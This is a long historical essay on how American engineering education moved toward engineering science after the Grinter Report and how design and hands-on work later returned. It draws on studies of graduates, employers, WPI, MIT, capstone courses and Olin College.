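Robinson and Faulkner quote Feisel and Rosa, who found that some colleges with falling enrolments had also reduced laboratory courses to save money and had cited the Grinter Report as their reason. The report offered little support for this, since it treated the laboratory as the place where students learned the experimental method.

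By Allison's figures, American colleges awarded 460 doctorates in engineering in 1950 and 1,378 in 1963, while bachelor's degrees fell from nearly 53,000 to under 30,000. The ratio rose from one doctorate for every 115 bachelor's degrees to one for every 22. This overstates the change a little, because returning veterans had enlarged the class of 1950. The number of doctorates had still tripled, though Terman was not satisfied even with this growth.

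Colleges now expected new professors to have doctorates, and many of these professors had never worked outside a university. Their predecessors had taken summer jobs in industry, but the new professors did research instead, with graduate students doing much of the work.

The federal government paid for most of this. In the 1930s trade associations were the main sponsors of engineering research, and a large project was worth a few thousand dollars a year. After 1945 federal grants were worth "hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars a year", according to Seely, quoted in Robinson and Faulkner. A single grant could support a whole graduate programme, including its buildings and equipment. The Office of Naval Research and the Atomic Energy Commission were the biggest sponsors at first, and the other armed services soon followed. Military planners believed that the next war would leave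 no time to catch up, so they paid for basic work in the engineering sciences as well as for weapons.

Some colleges took a different approach. From the late 1940s, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) gave all its engineering students one degree, called "engineering", and left specialisation until later. Its dean, L. M. K. Boelter, thought that students should first learn what the branches had in common. Several other colleges, including Dartmouth and Case, adopted unified courses, and the Ford Foundation gave UCLA about $1.2 million to continue and evaluate its programme. This was the kind of experiment that Grinter's committee had asked for. Critics, notably at MIT and Caltech, said that a college without specialised departments would not do enough research to keep its teaching fresh.

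The change was also less thorough than it looked from the new course lists. Allison wrote in 1964 that large areas of engineering education were still untouched, and he suspected that some professors still taught thermodynamics as they had in 1948. Some small colleges had no courses in feedback control (how a machine corrects its own errors, as a thermostat does) or in computing, and could meet ECPD's requirement for a year of engineering science without them.

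Students also did not necessarily use the mathematics they had learned, although the committee had insisted that engineering courses make full use of it. Robinson and Faulkner describe a recent study, led by Faulkner, that found very little calculus in core engineering courses beyond the simplest operations, such as integrating polynomials. Robinson separately found that older introductory textbooks on electric circuits drew on much more of the physics of electricity and magnetism than recent ones do. If these findings hold for other subjects, many colleges have required the science without giving students the understanding it was meant to provide.

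### What caused the change?

Robinson and Faulkner argue that the Grinter Report gets too much of the blame. Colleges neglected design, ran routine laboratories and left little room for experiment, all of which the committee had advised against. They conclude that other pressures changed the curriculum and that the report was mostly convenient to cite.

They are right about the text, at least on design and laboratories. They are less convincing when they say that the committee essentially agreed with modern critics who want less calculus. In the passage they quote, the committee wrote that competence with simple differential equations was close to the "minimum acceptability" for any satisfactory course, and that engineering was making growing demands on advanced mathematics. It was setting a minimum that it expected to rise.

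The Grinter Report also had effects that Grinter's committee did not want. The committee gave numbers to ECPD, an accrediting body that had said it was looking for them, and ECPD kept the ones for science but halved the one for design. Without the report, ECPD would have had to find its figures elsewhere and might well have taken longer to agree on them.

Downey gives more weight to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Americans saw it as a triumph of Soviet science, and the government responded by funding research and education. By 1959 the National Science Foundation, the main federal sponsor of basic research outside the military, was spending 45% of its budget on education. Downey argues that the report succeeded because a curriculum meant for ordinary industry turned out to suit the Cold War. He notes that the report never mentions the communist threat and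 that its early drafts neglected graduate study, which would have been odd in a plan for military research.

Sputnik can explain only part of the shift, because Terman, Brown and Hollister had all started before 1957, and military money was already flowing by then. Sputnik probably made it easier to persuade the colleges that were still hesitating, and harder to argue in public for less science.

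Seely regards federal money as the crucial cause, which would explain why design lost ground while engineering science gained. A professor who worked on the flow of gas in rocket engines could get a grant, hire graduate students and publish the results. His students became professors and taught what they knew, and new findings reached undergraduate courses in a few years. A professor who was good at designing pumps had no comparable source of money, and his experience was hard to publish. Chenea noticed the effect on students, who found design courses less exciting than engineering science. His remedy was to start research on design itself, to give design professors new ideas to teach.

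Theory also took less time to teach. One professor can explain a formula to a hundred students and mark their answers quickly, because each problem has one right answer. If those students each designed a refrigerator, someone would have to judge a hundred different designs. The time saved mattered more once professors also had research to do.

But the money went mainly to a limited number of universities. In 1962 a presidential panel led by Edwin Gilliland of MIT, with Terman as a member, made it a national goal to spread centres of excellence more widely, which suggests they were still concentrated. Colleges that received few grants also changed their courses, though the grants cannot have influenced them much directly. These colleges had to satisfy ECPD, and they hired new professors from the universities with grants. So money seems the best explanation for what the leading colleges did,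 and accreditation for why the others had to follow.

Industry had less say than in Wickenden's time. Downey quotes Seely's judgement that by 1968 "the only patron that mattered was government", but this overstates the separation between government and industry. Much of the government's money went to private defence contractors, which employed 20% to 30% of the country's engineers and scientists. These companies wanted graduates who could work on missiles and radar, and the new courses suited them quite well.

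### Hollister, Walker and the Goals Report

Hollister had commissioned the study, and Eric Walker, the dean of engineering at Pennsylvania State University and later its president, had campaigned for engineering science in the same years. By the 1960s neither was happy with the result. Seely says they disliked a kind of engineering science that had lost touch with industry and real design problems. In his article on the period, Seely concludes that the colleges changed their original plans as they carried them out.

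Walker got the chance to address this when ASEE put him in charge of its next large study, *Goals of Engineering Education*, which appeared in 1968. Many engineers hoped for a correction. Walker's successor as dean complained that colleges taught students everything except how to be an engineer.

Walker did not try to shift the balance back towards practice. He was a university president as the baby boom generation reached college, and planning for growth took up much of his attention. His staff borrowed their forecasting method from California's master plans for higher education, published in 1960, and for engineering, published in 1965. They plotted past degree numbers on a scale where steady percentage growth makes a straight line, then extended the lines into the future.

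According to Allison's figures, colleges awarded 9,600 master's degrees in engineering in 1963, more than twice as many as seven years before. If that number kept doubling every seven years while bachelor's degrees stayed at 30,000 a year, master's degrees would outnumber bachelor's degrees by about 1975.

Walker's committee made a similar forecast and recommended making the master's the first professional degree in engineering. The degree would not name a branch of engineering, just as a Master of Business Administration does not name an industry. A fifth year, which Wickenden's study had declined to recommend, could have eased the crowded timetable and perhaps made room for design without cutting any science.

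The forecast was wrong because it assumed that the share of students staying on would keep growing at the same pace, whatever happened to jobs and budgets. Engineering was a common way for young people from poorer families to move up, and many of them wanted a salary after four years. Companies were willing to hire them then, and some graduates went back later for a master's. Cornell had tried a compulsory five-year course under Hollister, but a college that required five years had to compete with others that still took four. State governments did not want to pay for the extra year, especially when their budgets tightened in the 1970s.

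Most colleges ignored the recommendation, and the quarrel over it damaged ASEE's claim to speak for engineering educators. ECPD had treated ASEE as the body that decided what engineers should learn, but now acted more on its own. Later renamed ABET, it continued to check degrees against required amounts of each subject until it replaced that system with EC2000 at the end of the century.

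## What did critics say science-trained engineers lacked, and were they right?

Critics objected to engineering science within ten years of the Grinter Report, and some of them worked inside the colleges. Myron Tribus, the dean of engineering at Dartmouth, told Allison in 1964 that a student who wanted to master science but not use it "ought not call himself an engineer". Allen Rosenstein of UCLA called design "the essence of engineering". Tribus and Rosenstein had spent three years examining UCLA's courses with a colleague. They concluded that students needed both a strong grounding in science and well-organised experience of design, so they were not asking for a return to shop training.

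Over the next few decades, some critics said that colleges had stopped teaching design, and others said that graduates had no feel for machines and materials. Employers often said that graduates did not understand how a company worked. A graduate could have any of these weaknesses without the others.

### Why design lost its place

Herbert Simon, who taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh and later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made the complaint about design in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). His argument runs roughly like this:

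1. Scientists study how things are. Engineers, doctors, architects and managers have to decide how things ought to be, so design is central to their work.
2. As professional schools became more like the rest of the university, they wanted its respect, and universities respect subjects that are rigorous and that a professor can set out formally.
3. What people knew about design was mostly informal and intuitive, and looked more like a cookery book than a science.
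4. The schools therefore dropped design and taught natural science. In Simon's view, engineering schools turned into schools of physics and mathematics.

Simon's remedy was to make design rigorous enough to teach. In *What We Know About Learning*, a speech to engineering teachers (Simon, 1997), he said that most theories of decision-making explain how to choose from a given list of options. Designers start without a list and spend most of their time producing options. Their goals also change along the way, for example when an architect notices that a door needs room to swing open. Simon thought researchers could study how good designers do this, and then teach it.

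Simon's explanation is hard to separate from Seely's, which attributes the change mainly to federal money, because the agencies tended to fund the kind of work that scientists respected. Simon also exaggerated the loss. ECPD still required half a year of analysis and design, and when Simon arrived at Carnegie around 1949, the college already had a plan that centred engineering education on problem solving.

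### The feel for machines

The historian Eugene Ferguson worried instead about the loss of visual thinking. In *The Mind's Eye* (1977), he argued that designers think in pictures and make many decisions that science does not settle. In his book *Engineering and the Mind's Eye* (1992), he blamed the colleges for neglecting this kind of thinking.

Ferguson adapted the book into an article, *How Engineers Lose Touch*, for the magazine *Invention & Technology*. Until the 1960s, by his account, students drew and redrew machines, worked in foundries and metalworking shops, and visited power plants and steel mills, where company engineers explained what they were seeing. By the 1980s colleges had dropped most of this, and students got precise answers from computer programs about objects they had never handled. Ferguson thought that their judgment suffered and that nearly all engineering failures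 come from "faulty judgments rather than faulty calculations".

One of his examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. For more than two hours, an indicator on the control panel showed a relief valve as shut when it was stuck open and the reactor was short of coolant. The indicator showed only whether the electromagnet that opened the valve was switched off. Its designer had assumed that a spring would always close the valve once the magnet was off. The mistake was in that assumption, not in the arithmetic, and a designer who had dealt with sticky valves might have connected the indicator to the valve itself.

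Ferguson describes a less deadly failure in more detail, which makes his theory easier to test. In 1986 General Electric started selling refrigerators with a new rotary design for the compressor, the pump that squeezes the coolant. Refrigerator makers had used piston compressors since the 1920s, but managers expected rotary ones to be much cheaper to make. Rotary compressors worked well in air conditioners, where a stream of air cools the compressor and the oil sealed inside it. A refrigerator has no such airstream, and the designers did not add one.

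General Electric's designers had little experience with rotary compressors, but they refused a consultant's suggestion to work with a Japanese firm that had designed them before. A former associate said the chief design engineer "figured you didn't need previous compressor-design experience". The company cut the endurance tests short. No compressor had failed, but the technician who ran the tests, who had worked in the laboratory for thirty years, reported discoloured metal, worn-looking bearings and a black, oily crust. His superiors ignored him. The first refrigerators broke down almost a year later, and the company replaced more than a million compressors at a cost of about $450 million.

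The chief engineer's attitude is what Ferguson would expect from someone who had learned engineering mainly on paper. But he does not report where or when any of the designers studied. A chief engineer who was 50 in 1986 would have graduated in about 1958, when, by Ferguson's own dates, students were still drawing and visiting factories.

They could also have used engineering science to predict the heat problem. Suppose a compressor gives off 90 watts of heat. If its casing loses 4.5 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air blowing past, it will settle at 20°C above the air temperature. In still air, it might lose only 1.5 watts per degree and settle at 60°C above. A student who had taken heat transfer could do this calculation in a minute.

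The company also had, in the technician, the practical knowledge that Ferguson says engineers were losing, but his superiors discounted it because of his rank. Some shop training might have taught the designers to take him more seriously, but it would not have given them more time. The Wall Street Journal, whose account Ferguson used, blamed unreasonable production deadlines as well as poor design judgment.

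Two of the other failures Ferguson cites happened before the postwar curriculum existed, so it cannot have caused them. A railway bridge near Quebec collapsed during construction in 1907, and the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge fell in 1940. Alfred Pugsley, a British structural engineer, thought the designers at Tacoma Narrows should have known more aerodynamics, which is an argument for more science. David Billington of Princeton thought they should have known more history, because wind had wrecked very similar bridges in the nineteenth century.

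Ferguson collected many of his recent cases from newspapers, in a folder he labelled "failure". These cases show that engineers with excellent methods of calculation still made bad judgments. But he had no figures on how often engineers failed before and after the colleges changed, so he could not show that their judgment had become worse.

### Marks out of ten from employers

Christopher Magee, who spent his career at the Ford Motor Company before moving to MIT, drew up a list in the 1980s of what successful engineers did well. He used it to mentor new recruits. Magee (2003), in *Needs and Possibilities for Engineering Education*, gave the typical graduate of a top-twenty American engineering school a grade for each item:

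| What an engineer should be able to do | Grade |
|---|---|
| Use mathematical models to improve a concept | C |
| Work out quickly how things work | C− |
| Create a concept | C− |
| Find out what customers want | D |
| Build a prototype | D |
| Test a prototype thoroughly | D |
| Judge whether what suits the customer also suits the company | D− |

Most of these recruits had earned As and Bs in college. Magee found that graduates of cooperative courses did substantially better on the skills that ordinary degrees left out, though employers and colleges may also have picked abler students for those courses.

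An A on this scale meant performing as well as a successful practising engineer, so almost any beginner, including a good apprentice, would have got low marks. Magee admitted that the grades were his personal judgements. He also used a similar list from Boeing, the aircraft maker, and gave graduates only a C for mathematics and engineering science fundamentals. Even if colleges had given up practical training to make room for science, Magee did not think their students had learned the science especially well.

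American employers were less critical of graduates' technical ability in a survey by Lisa Lattuca and colleagues, published in 2006. *A Qualitative Study of the Early Work Experiences of Recent Graduates* (Korte, Sheppard and Jordan, 2008) reports that 92% of these employers thought new graduates were at least adequately prepared to use mathematics, science and technical skills, and 82% thought they were at least adequately prepared to solve problems. But 25% called them inadequate at communication and teamwork, and 48% at understanding how an organisation works and what limits it sets. The most common of these complaints, about understanding organisations, is different from Simon's about design or Ferguson's about the feel for machines. The survey came two decades after Magee wrote his list, and after the accreditors had changed their rules, so employers in the 1980s might have answered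 differently.

### What calculation leaves out

Walter Vincenti of Stanford made his name in supersonic aerodynamics, so he had nothing against theory. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), he used the history of aircraft to work out what engineers know besides science. The structural engineer Schmidt (2008) quotes his conclusion that technology is "an autonomous body of knowledge", different from the scientific knowledge it draws on. Vincenti divided what designers know into six categories, and all six apply to General Electric's compressor:

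| Vincenti's category | Example for a compressor | Can engineers get it by calculating? |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | A piston or a rotating part can squeeze the gas | No, but they can compare the two |
| Criteria and specifications | It must run for fifteen years without repair | No, somebody has to choose the target |
| Theoretical tools | Equations for heat flow and gas pressure | Yes |
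| Quantitative data | How thin the oil becomes at 90°C | Partly, but much of it comes from measurement |
| Practical considerations | How exactly the factory can make a million copies of a part | No |
| Design instrumentalities, or ways of going about design | Knowing when a successful test is not reassuring | No |

Engineering science courses dealt mostly with theoretical tools and some of the data. The designers at General Electric chose a workable concept but misjudged the practical considerations. They specified parts more exact than those in any mass-produced machine and overlooked the airstream.

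One of Vincenti's cases shows how engineers acquire practical knowledge. As aeroplanes became faster in the 1930s, the domed heads of the rivets that held their aluminium skins together caused too much drag. Builders wanted flush rivets, whose cone-shaped heads sit in recesses, level with the skin. They knew from aerodynamics why flush rivets were worth having, but they still had to work out how to make and fit them in large numbers.

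An eighth-inch rivet with a conical head a tenth of an inch wider than its shank needs a recess 0.062 inches deep if the sides of the cone meet at 78 degrees, 0.042 inches at 100 degrees, and 0.023 inches at 130 degrees. Early rivets covered this whole range of angles. Aircraft skins were often only a few hundredths of an inch thick, so a shallow head was attractive, but it gave the rivet less grip. Where the skin was too thin to cut a recess, workers had to press a dimple into it.

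Engineers could calculate the depths with trigonometry, but not whether the dimple would crack the metal, or whether a crew could fit thousands of rivets a day without leaving some too high and others too low. Aircraft companies such as Douglas, Northrop and Bell found out by inventing tools and testing the results, and 100 degrees eventually became the standard angle for rivet heads. *Flush Riveting Considerations for Quantity Production* (Berlin, 1939) leaves out aerodynamics and concentrates on matters such as tools, production methods and costs.

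Stacey, Eckert and colleagues argue in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* that Vincenti's list has no proper place for explicit methods, meaning step-by-step procedures for getting a result. In failure modes and effects analysis, for example, engineers list the ways a product could fail, then judge how likely and how serious each failure is and how anyone would detect it. One entry might be that a valve sticks open while its indicator shows it shut.

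The quality of the list depends on the engineers who make it, so the method is not a calculation, but a teacher can explain its steps in a classroom. Ferguson wrote as though anything mathematics could not supply had to come from intuition and experience, and methods like this one are a partial exception. They also support Simon's view that colleges could teach parts of design systematically.

### Can people write tacit knowledge down?

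Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, gave the best-known account of why some knowledge is hard to put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi's explanation was that all skilled work relies on clues that people use without noticing them separately. A carpenter driving a nail watches the nail. He uses the feeling of the hammer's handle against his palm to guide the blow, but he does not attend to that feeling, and if he starts concentrating on his palm, he will probably miss. An apprentice who watches and copies a master can therefore pick up rules that the master does not know he is following.

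Polanyi's favourite example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve pushes the bicycle upright again. The radius of the curve that balances a given lean is

r = v² / (g × tan θ)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of the lean. At 5 metres per second, a cyclist leaning at 5 degrees has to follow a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, the radius is only about 7 metres. Cyclists manage this without knowing the formula, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off.

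The usual objection is that much "tacit" knowledge is knowledge that nobody has written down yet. Simon's work in psychology supports this. He held that intuition is mostly recognition. Experts in the fields psychologists had studied, including chess, had learned to recognise at least 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. A doctor recognises an illness much as people recognise their own mothers, quickly and without being able to list the features they used. Researchers can still find out which features the doctor is responding to, and teachers can design exercises around them.

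Simon told a story about Robert Doherty, a president of Carnegie who had worked at General Electric as a young engineer. When Doherty got stuck on a problem, he would talk to a famous older engineer. (The printed speech has "Stiglitz", presumably a mistake for Charles Steinmetz.) The older man only asked questions, but within fifteen minutes Doherty would have the answer. One morning Doherty stopped on the way, asked himself what the questions would be, and solved the problem alone. The older man's apparent gift was partly a set of questions that a pupil could learn to ask himself.

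Engineers have often written down what used to depend on feel. A machinist might sense that a shaft needed a rounded corner, and Timoshenko and Jacobsen produced a table that any designer could use to choose the radius. Some knowledge is unwritten for ordinary reasons. Korte and colleagues interviewed a new engineer who had inherited a test procedure that a colleague started two or three years earlier and never finished.

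But a designer with the table of radii no longer needs the machinist's feel for corners, whereas a cyclist with the bicycle formula needs just as much practice as before. Simon's numbers also imply that practice takes a long time. Someone who learned 20 new patterns a day, 250 days a year, would need ten years to reach 50,000. Simon saw no reason why engineers should be very different from doctors or chess players. If he was right, a four-year degree could not produce an expert, even with every pattern written down.

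### New engineers at work

James Trevelyan, an engineering professor at the University of Western Australia, studied what engineers do all day. *Mind the Gaps* (Trevelyan, 2010) draws on more than 120 interviews with engineers in Australia, India, Pakistan and Brunei, along with surveys and workplace observation. In one survey, early-career engineers reported spending 60% of their time dealing with other people: 32% talking and listening, and 28% in writing. More experienced engineers spent about the same share.

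A young mechanical engineer working on an offshore oil and gas platform wrote instructions for the subcontractors who would install cables, pipes and other small items. She gathered drawings, described how to weld and paint, and planned inspections. She was not designing the platform or solving the kind of technical problem that colleges set, but if she left something out, the subcontractors might build something different from what the designers intended.

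Trevelyan counted more than 150 aspects of practice and kinds of specialised knowledge, even within one branch of engineering. Most were unwritten, and he thought nobody could learn them all in a working lifetime. Engineers therefore had to get help from people who knew things they did not, usually without the authority to order it. He also cites a few small studies in which college grades predicted little about how well new engineers performed, as Thorndike had found at General Electric.

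Trevelyan conducted most of his interviews outside the United States, and the 60% depends on how engineers remembered their time. Even if engineers spend much of their time with other people, that does not show that colleges could teach them to work with others well. But his findings count against some of the critics as well as the science curriculum. He puts Ferguson among the writers who treat engineering as nearly the same as design, and he thinks design and technical problem solving are only part of the work.

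Early in 2007, Korte and colleagues interviewed 17 new graduates at one large American manufacturer, for 50 to 90 minutes each. All had worked there for less than two years, and most of the company's new engineers were mechanical or electrical. They asked each graduate to describe two problems they had worked on and how they had solved them. The company's managers chose whom to interview, so the sample may have left out people who were struggling.

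The graduates said college had given them a way of thinking about problems, and they used it. College homework, exams and laboratory tests had also taught some of them to tell whether an answer was roughly reasonable. This is a small part of the judgment that Ferguson thought colleges had stopped developing.

Science-trained engineers were less ready for problems with missing data and no agreed answer. They also had to learn why their company cared about some projects more than others, when it was too late to change a part, and how to present results to people who would lose money because of those results. One manager warned a newcomer that colleagues who did not know him might leave his request waiting for a year.

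New engineers learned mainly from the people they worked beside. A newcomer usually got a small piece of a problem that somebody else had defined, and asked colleagues what it was for. This is close to how Jervis learned on the Erie Canal, except that the newcomers already knew the mathematics. One of them thought a person with the right aptitude could skip college and learn almost the same things in four years at work, as R. T. Crane had argued in 1909. The same engineer also said that almost everything in the job drew on what they had learned at college.

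It is less clear how long all this takes. Some of these engineers still did not understand how the whole product worked after as much as two years, but a single interview cannot show when they would. Other interview studies are also small. Ahn, Dong and Akinci-Ceylan interviewed 26 newly hired aerospace engineers for *Actions Recent Engineering Graduates Undertake to Integrate into the Workplace*, and Nittala drew on interviews with 23 early-career engineers at large manufacturers.

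The critics were right that graduates still had a lot to learn and that most of it was not calculation. The interviews give less support to the idea that colleges could have taught it. For example, knowing whom to ask about a noisy part at one company doesn't help an engineer at another. Paretti, in *Exploring the social and cultural dimensions of learning for recent engineering graduates*, used journals and interviews to study the same move from college to work, and focused on the change of setting, whereas many earlier researchers had focused on missing skills.

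### The case for the defence

Employers and senior engineers complained about engineers' training long before 1955, as Jervis did in 1830, Holley in 1876 and the practising engineers in Mann's study in 1918. Magee himself notes that people had been arguing about science and practice in engineering education for 150 years. An employer who compares a beginner with an experienced colleague will always find something missing, so the complaints of the 1980s do not show that the science curriculum had made graduates worse.

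Engineers with a scientific education also created products that no machine shop could have developed by trial and error. In 1967 Andrew Viterbi, who had studied electrical engineering at MIT, published a method for recovering a message from a noisy signal. The receiver finds the possible message that best fits the signal it received, without checking each possibility separately. Viterbi and Irwin Jacobs, a former MIT professor who had co-written a textbook on communication theory, helped found Qualcomm in 1985, and a great many mobile phones came to use the method.

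Viterbi and Jacobs, like Jervis, were exceptional, so their success is weak evidence about the average graduate. It does show what the country would have risked by going back to the courses of 1940. According to Magee, though, most people who complained about the lack of practice did not want students to understand less mathematics and science.

Defenders could also say that colleges were never supposed to complete an engineer's training, since Grinter's committee had left the teaching of current practice to employers. The large companies it consulted had supported the science-based curriculum, but they could not promise that other employers would provide this training.

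Some big firms did teach their engineers. At Ford, new engineers graded themselves on Magee's list and then reviewed the results with a senior engineer. Rolls-Royce's aerospace business in Britain put its graduate trainees into groups of four to design and make things for internal clients. General Electric had once run a summer camp for its engineers and managers on Association Island, although the National Research Council's *Engineering as Social Practice* (1985) treats it largely as a way to build company loyalty.

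Nobody seems to have counted how many firms trained their graduates properly. A count would have to include small firms, which could rarely spare anyone to teach. Even within one large company, the training depended on luck. One engineer interviewed by Korte and colleagues had a coworker who stayed late to make 60 slides explaining every cut and screw in a job, and the two of them took the technicians through it the next morning. Other engineers at the same company spent weeks on busywork and hardly spoke to the people around them.

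## How did design and hands-on work return?

Colleges brought design back piece by piece. Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI), which had opened a century earlier with a factory on campus, was one of the first to do it on a large scale, partly to save itself. In 1968 it admitted 850 of its 1,400 applicants, but only 350 enrolled. The Vietnam War and the environmental movement had put many young people off engineering. WPI's curriculum was also very rigid. A man who studied civil engineering there in the 1950s remembered having a single elective in his last semester. In 1970 the faculty voted to replace almost the whole undergraduate programme.

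### Worcester drops its required courses

Under the new "WPI Plan", students no longer had to take particular academic courses. To graduate, they had to:

- complete a project in their own field, equal to about seven weeks of full-time work
- complete a second project, which most students used to study how technology affects society
- take five related humanities courses and write a paper on the same theme
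- pass a competency examination, in which they usually spent two or three days on a practical problem and then defended their answer aloud.

One mechanical engineering student was asked in an exam whether lighting a fire at home between October and March really helps to heat the house. The question included little else, so he had to choose a house and a method. He concluded that the fire made the furnace burn more fuel, because it also sent warm air from the house up the chimney. If a fire draws out 100 litres of air a second at 20°C, and air at 0°C leaks in to replace it, the furnace needs about 2.4 kilowatts to heat the incoming air.

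His main project came from Pratt & Whitney, which makes jet engines. If a turbine blade snaps at full speed, the engine casing has to stop it from flying into the cabin or the fuel tank. The company had been working on the problem for fifteen years. The student and his team read the earlier research, proposed a series of impact tests, built the apparatus and presented their results to about twenty of the company's engineers. By his account, their tests came closer to what happens in a real engine than the company's own.

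WPI's *The Best Laid Plans* (1997) describes how much work this took. The college had been running about 60 student projects a year and now needed enough for 1,200 registrations. William Grogan, the dean in charge, used to wake at four in the morning worrying about where to find them, until alumni sent in more ideas than he could use. The president described professors working 80 to 100 hours a week. WPI also replaced semesters with seven-week terms, so that students would not have to fit projects around five or six courses at once. The mathematicians objected that students could not learn their subject in such short terms.

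A 1995 review found that about a third of the technology-and-society projects done on campus involved too little work or were not good enough to count towards a degree. Projects done off campus, where an outside organisation usually wanted the answer, were generally excellent.

The accrediting body, ABET, did more damage to the Plan than the weak projects did. A team of senior evaluators approved it in 1972, but later teams wanted to see required courses in mathematics, science and engineering, and WPI had none. The faculty held out for over a decade, then in 1984 let departments set course requirements. Two years later they abolished the competency examination, which many students feared and many professors had never liked. The projects survived, and WPI now has more than 50 off-campus centres where students do them.

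### One kit for everybody

MIT's introductory design course, then numbered 2.70, had long required students to build a project of their own choice. Woodie Flowers, then a graduate student teaching on the course, told MIT News that some took so long to choose that they had to build in a frantic rush at the end. In 1970 he gave every student an identical kit of simple wooden and metal parts and asked them to make a device that would travel down a ramp in exactly three minutes.

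A solid ball rolls down a two-metre ramp tilted at 10 degrees in about two seconds, and the device has to take about a hundred times as long. A student could use friction to slow it, but friction changes with dust and damp. A toothed wheel that a pendulum releases one tooth at a time, as in a clock, would be steadier but harder to make.

Flowers had removed one of the most important design decisions, what to build, to give students more time for the others. All the machines then competed in public. The result did not affect the grade, so an ingenious machine that lost in the first round could still earn an A. In later years the machines had to fit into a box the size of a picnic hamper. Each had 45 seconds to perform tasks such as gathering ping-pong balls while a rival machine did the same.

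Caltech, Georgia Tech, Tulane and others set up similar classes. Flowers also helped start FIRST, a robot contest for high school students, which had 28 teams in 1992 and about 150,000 participants by around 2010. A later instructor at MIT offered students a project without the contest and was surprised that most preferred to compete.

### The final-year project

Far more students met design through a capstone course, a substantial design project in the final year. Researchers have surveyed these courses about every ten years since 1994. The *2005 National Survey of Engineering Capstone Design* (2006) had replies from 444 programmes at 232 institutions. *The 2015 Capstone Design Survey Results* (Howe, Rosenbauer and Poulos, 2017) had 522 replies from 256 institutions, and all but two respondents taught at an institution with a capstone course. A third of the courses were at least 25 years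 old, so they had started by 1990, and one was 126 years old.

By 2015 more than half of the courses lasted two semesters, a clear increase from 2005. Over three quarters put students in teams of three to five. Students were typically expected to work 7–9 hours a week, up from 4–6. Seventy per cent of respondents had outside sponsors, but just over half of those who gave figures received an average of $2,000 or less per project.

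Suppose a charity asks four students for a device that lets a person with the use of only one hand open jars. If each works eight hours a week for two semesters, they have about 900 hours between them. A problem set on the same subject might include a question that a student can answer in five minutes: if a lid 70 mm across takes a twist of 4 newton-metres (N·m) to open, and two rubber pads grip it from opposite sides with a coefficient of friction of 0.5, how hard must each pad press? The twist equals 2 × 0.5 × the force × 0.035 metres, so the force is about 114 newtons, roughly the weight of a 12 kg suitcase.

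The project might go like this:

1. The team visits some of the people who would use the device. It turns out that several of them find it harder to hold the jar still than to turn the lid, so the device has to grip the jar as well.
2. The students buy forty jars and measure them. Most lids open at 4 N·m or less, but the tightest takes 7, which would need 200 newtons on each pad. They have to decide whether to promise that the device will open every jar.
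3. They compare a hand-tightened clamp, a strap that tightens as the user pulls it, and an electric motor. The motor is the easiest to use, but it is expensive and nobody can put it in the sink. They choose the clamp.
4. They build it, and it works on every clean jar they try.
5. One of the users tries it on a jar of olives with oil on the lid, and it slips. The coefficient of friction has dropped to 0.2, so an ordinary lid now needs 286 newtons on each pad and the tightest needs 500.
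6. They can make the clamp stronger, but the user has to tighten it with one hand. They can cut teeth into the pads, which food will clog. They can go back to the strap, or tell people to wipe the lid first.

The same formula applies to both the problem set and the project. But the problem set supplied the values 4, 0.5 and 70, and the assumption that a clamp was the right thing to build. Students on the project had to find out or decide these for themselves.

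Some capstone students don't build anything. Chemical engineering students can't build a refinery, for example, and one instructor in the field told Howe and colleagues that the design work was entirely virtual. Capstone courses can also be crowded. Most had no more than 20 students for each professor who got teaching credit, but one had 170.

The next survey, reported in *The 2025 Capstone Survey* (Howe, Webster and Turner, 2026), received 512 replies from 301 institutions. Asked whether they cared more about the finished product or the process of designing it, nearly half of the instructors chose the process, more than in 2015. "We teach them to fish and don't really care what they catch," one of them wrote. The instructors' most common complaints were lack of time, students who would not commit, and the search for projects, which had one instructor looking for sponsors even at parties.

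### Design from the first year

A capstone course comes too late for students who have already dropped out. In the late 1980s Drexel University in Philadelphia started a programme for the first two years, in which engineers and professors from other subjects taught together in a laboratory. Students did practical projects while learning the mathematics and science, much as Charles Mann had recommended in 1918. Seven other institutions later joined.

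William Wulf, the president of the National Academy of Engineering, and George Fisher praised the programme in *A Makeover for Engineering Education* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002). They wrote that participating colleges had reported an 86% increase in first-year retention. That figure is hard to believe, because the same article puts the national dropout rate at a little over 40%. If the colleges had been keeping about 60% of their students, an 86% increase would put retention above 100%. The colleges may have started from a much lower rate, or 86% may have been the new retention rate.

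CDIO applied the same idea to whole degrees. The letters stand for conceive, design, implement and operate, the stages of a product's life. MIT's aeronautics department and three Swedish universities started the programme in 2000, and more than a hundred universities worldwide have since joined. A CDIO degree has an introductory engineering course in the first year and at least two projects in which students design and build something, one simple and one advanced. Students still take courses in subjects such as thermodynamics between the projects, but professors are supposed to teach teamwork and communication within them. Universities mostly grade themselves against the CDIO standards, so membership alone is weak evidence of what students do.

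The F. W. Olin Foundation had spent decades paying for buildings at other colleges. In the 1990s it decided to create its own, Olin College, near Boston, and gave more than $400 million. Thirty students came in 2001, a year before regular classes began, to help the professors try out ideas. In one trial, students who had taken no engineering courses had five weeks to build a pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger and measures the oxygen in the blood. Richard Miller, the college's first president, often told audiences that the students had succeeded.

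Olin students design and build things from their first year, and in their last year they work in teams for an outside organisation. The college has no academic departments and does not give its professors tenure. It has only about 400 students and is supported by a very large gift, so a state university with 5,000 engineering students could not simply copy it.

### Japan, the coalitions and EC2000

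In the 1980s the United States was importing far more than it exported, and Japanese companies were beating American ones at making cars and electronics. American universities were still very strong in research, so many people concluded that the country was weak at turning research into products. This gave government and industry a new reason to care how engineers learned to design.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) responded by paying for six coalitions of engineering colleges, at about $15 million each. The colleges in each coalition were supposed to work together to develop new ways of teaching and spread the ones that worked. The Drexel programme grew into one of these coalitions, called Gateway. But the colleges were not used to working together, and they often divided the money into separate research projects. Some changes to first courses and design teaching lasted, but the coalitions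 did not transform engineering education. In 2005 the National Academy of Engineering concluded that the previous decade's efforts had produced only "isolated instances of success".

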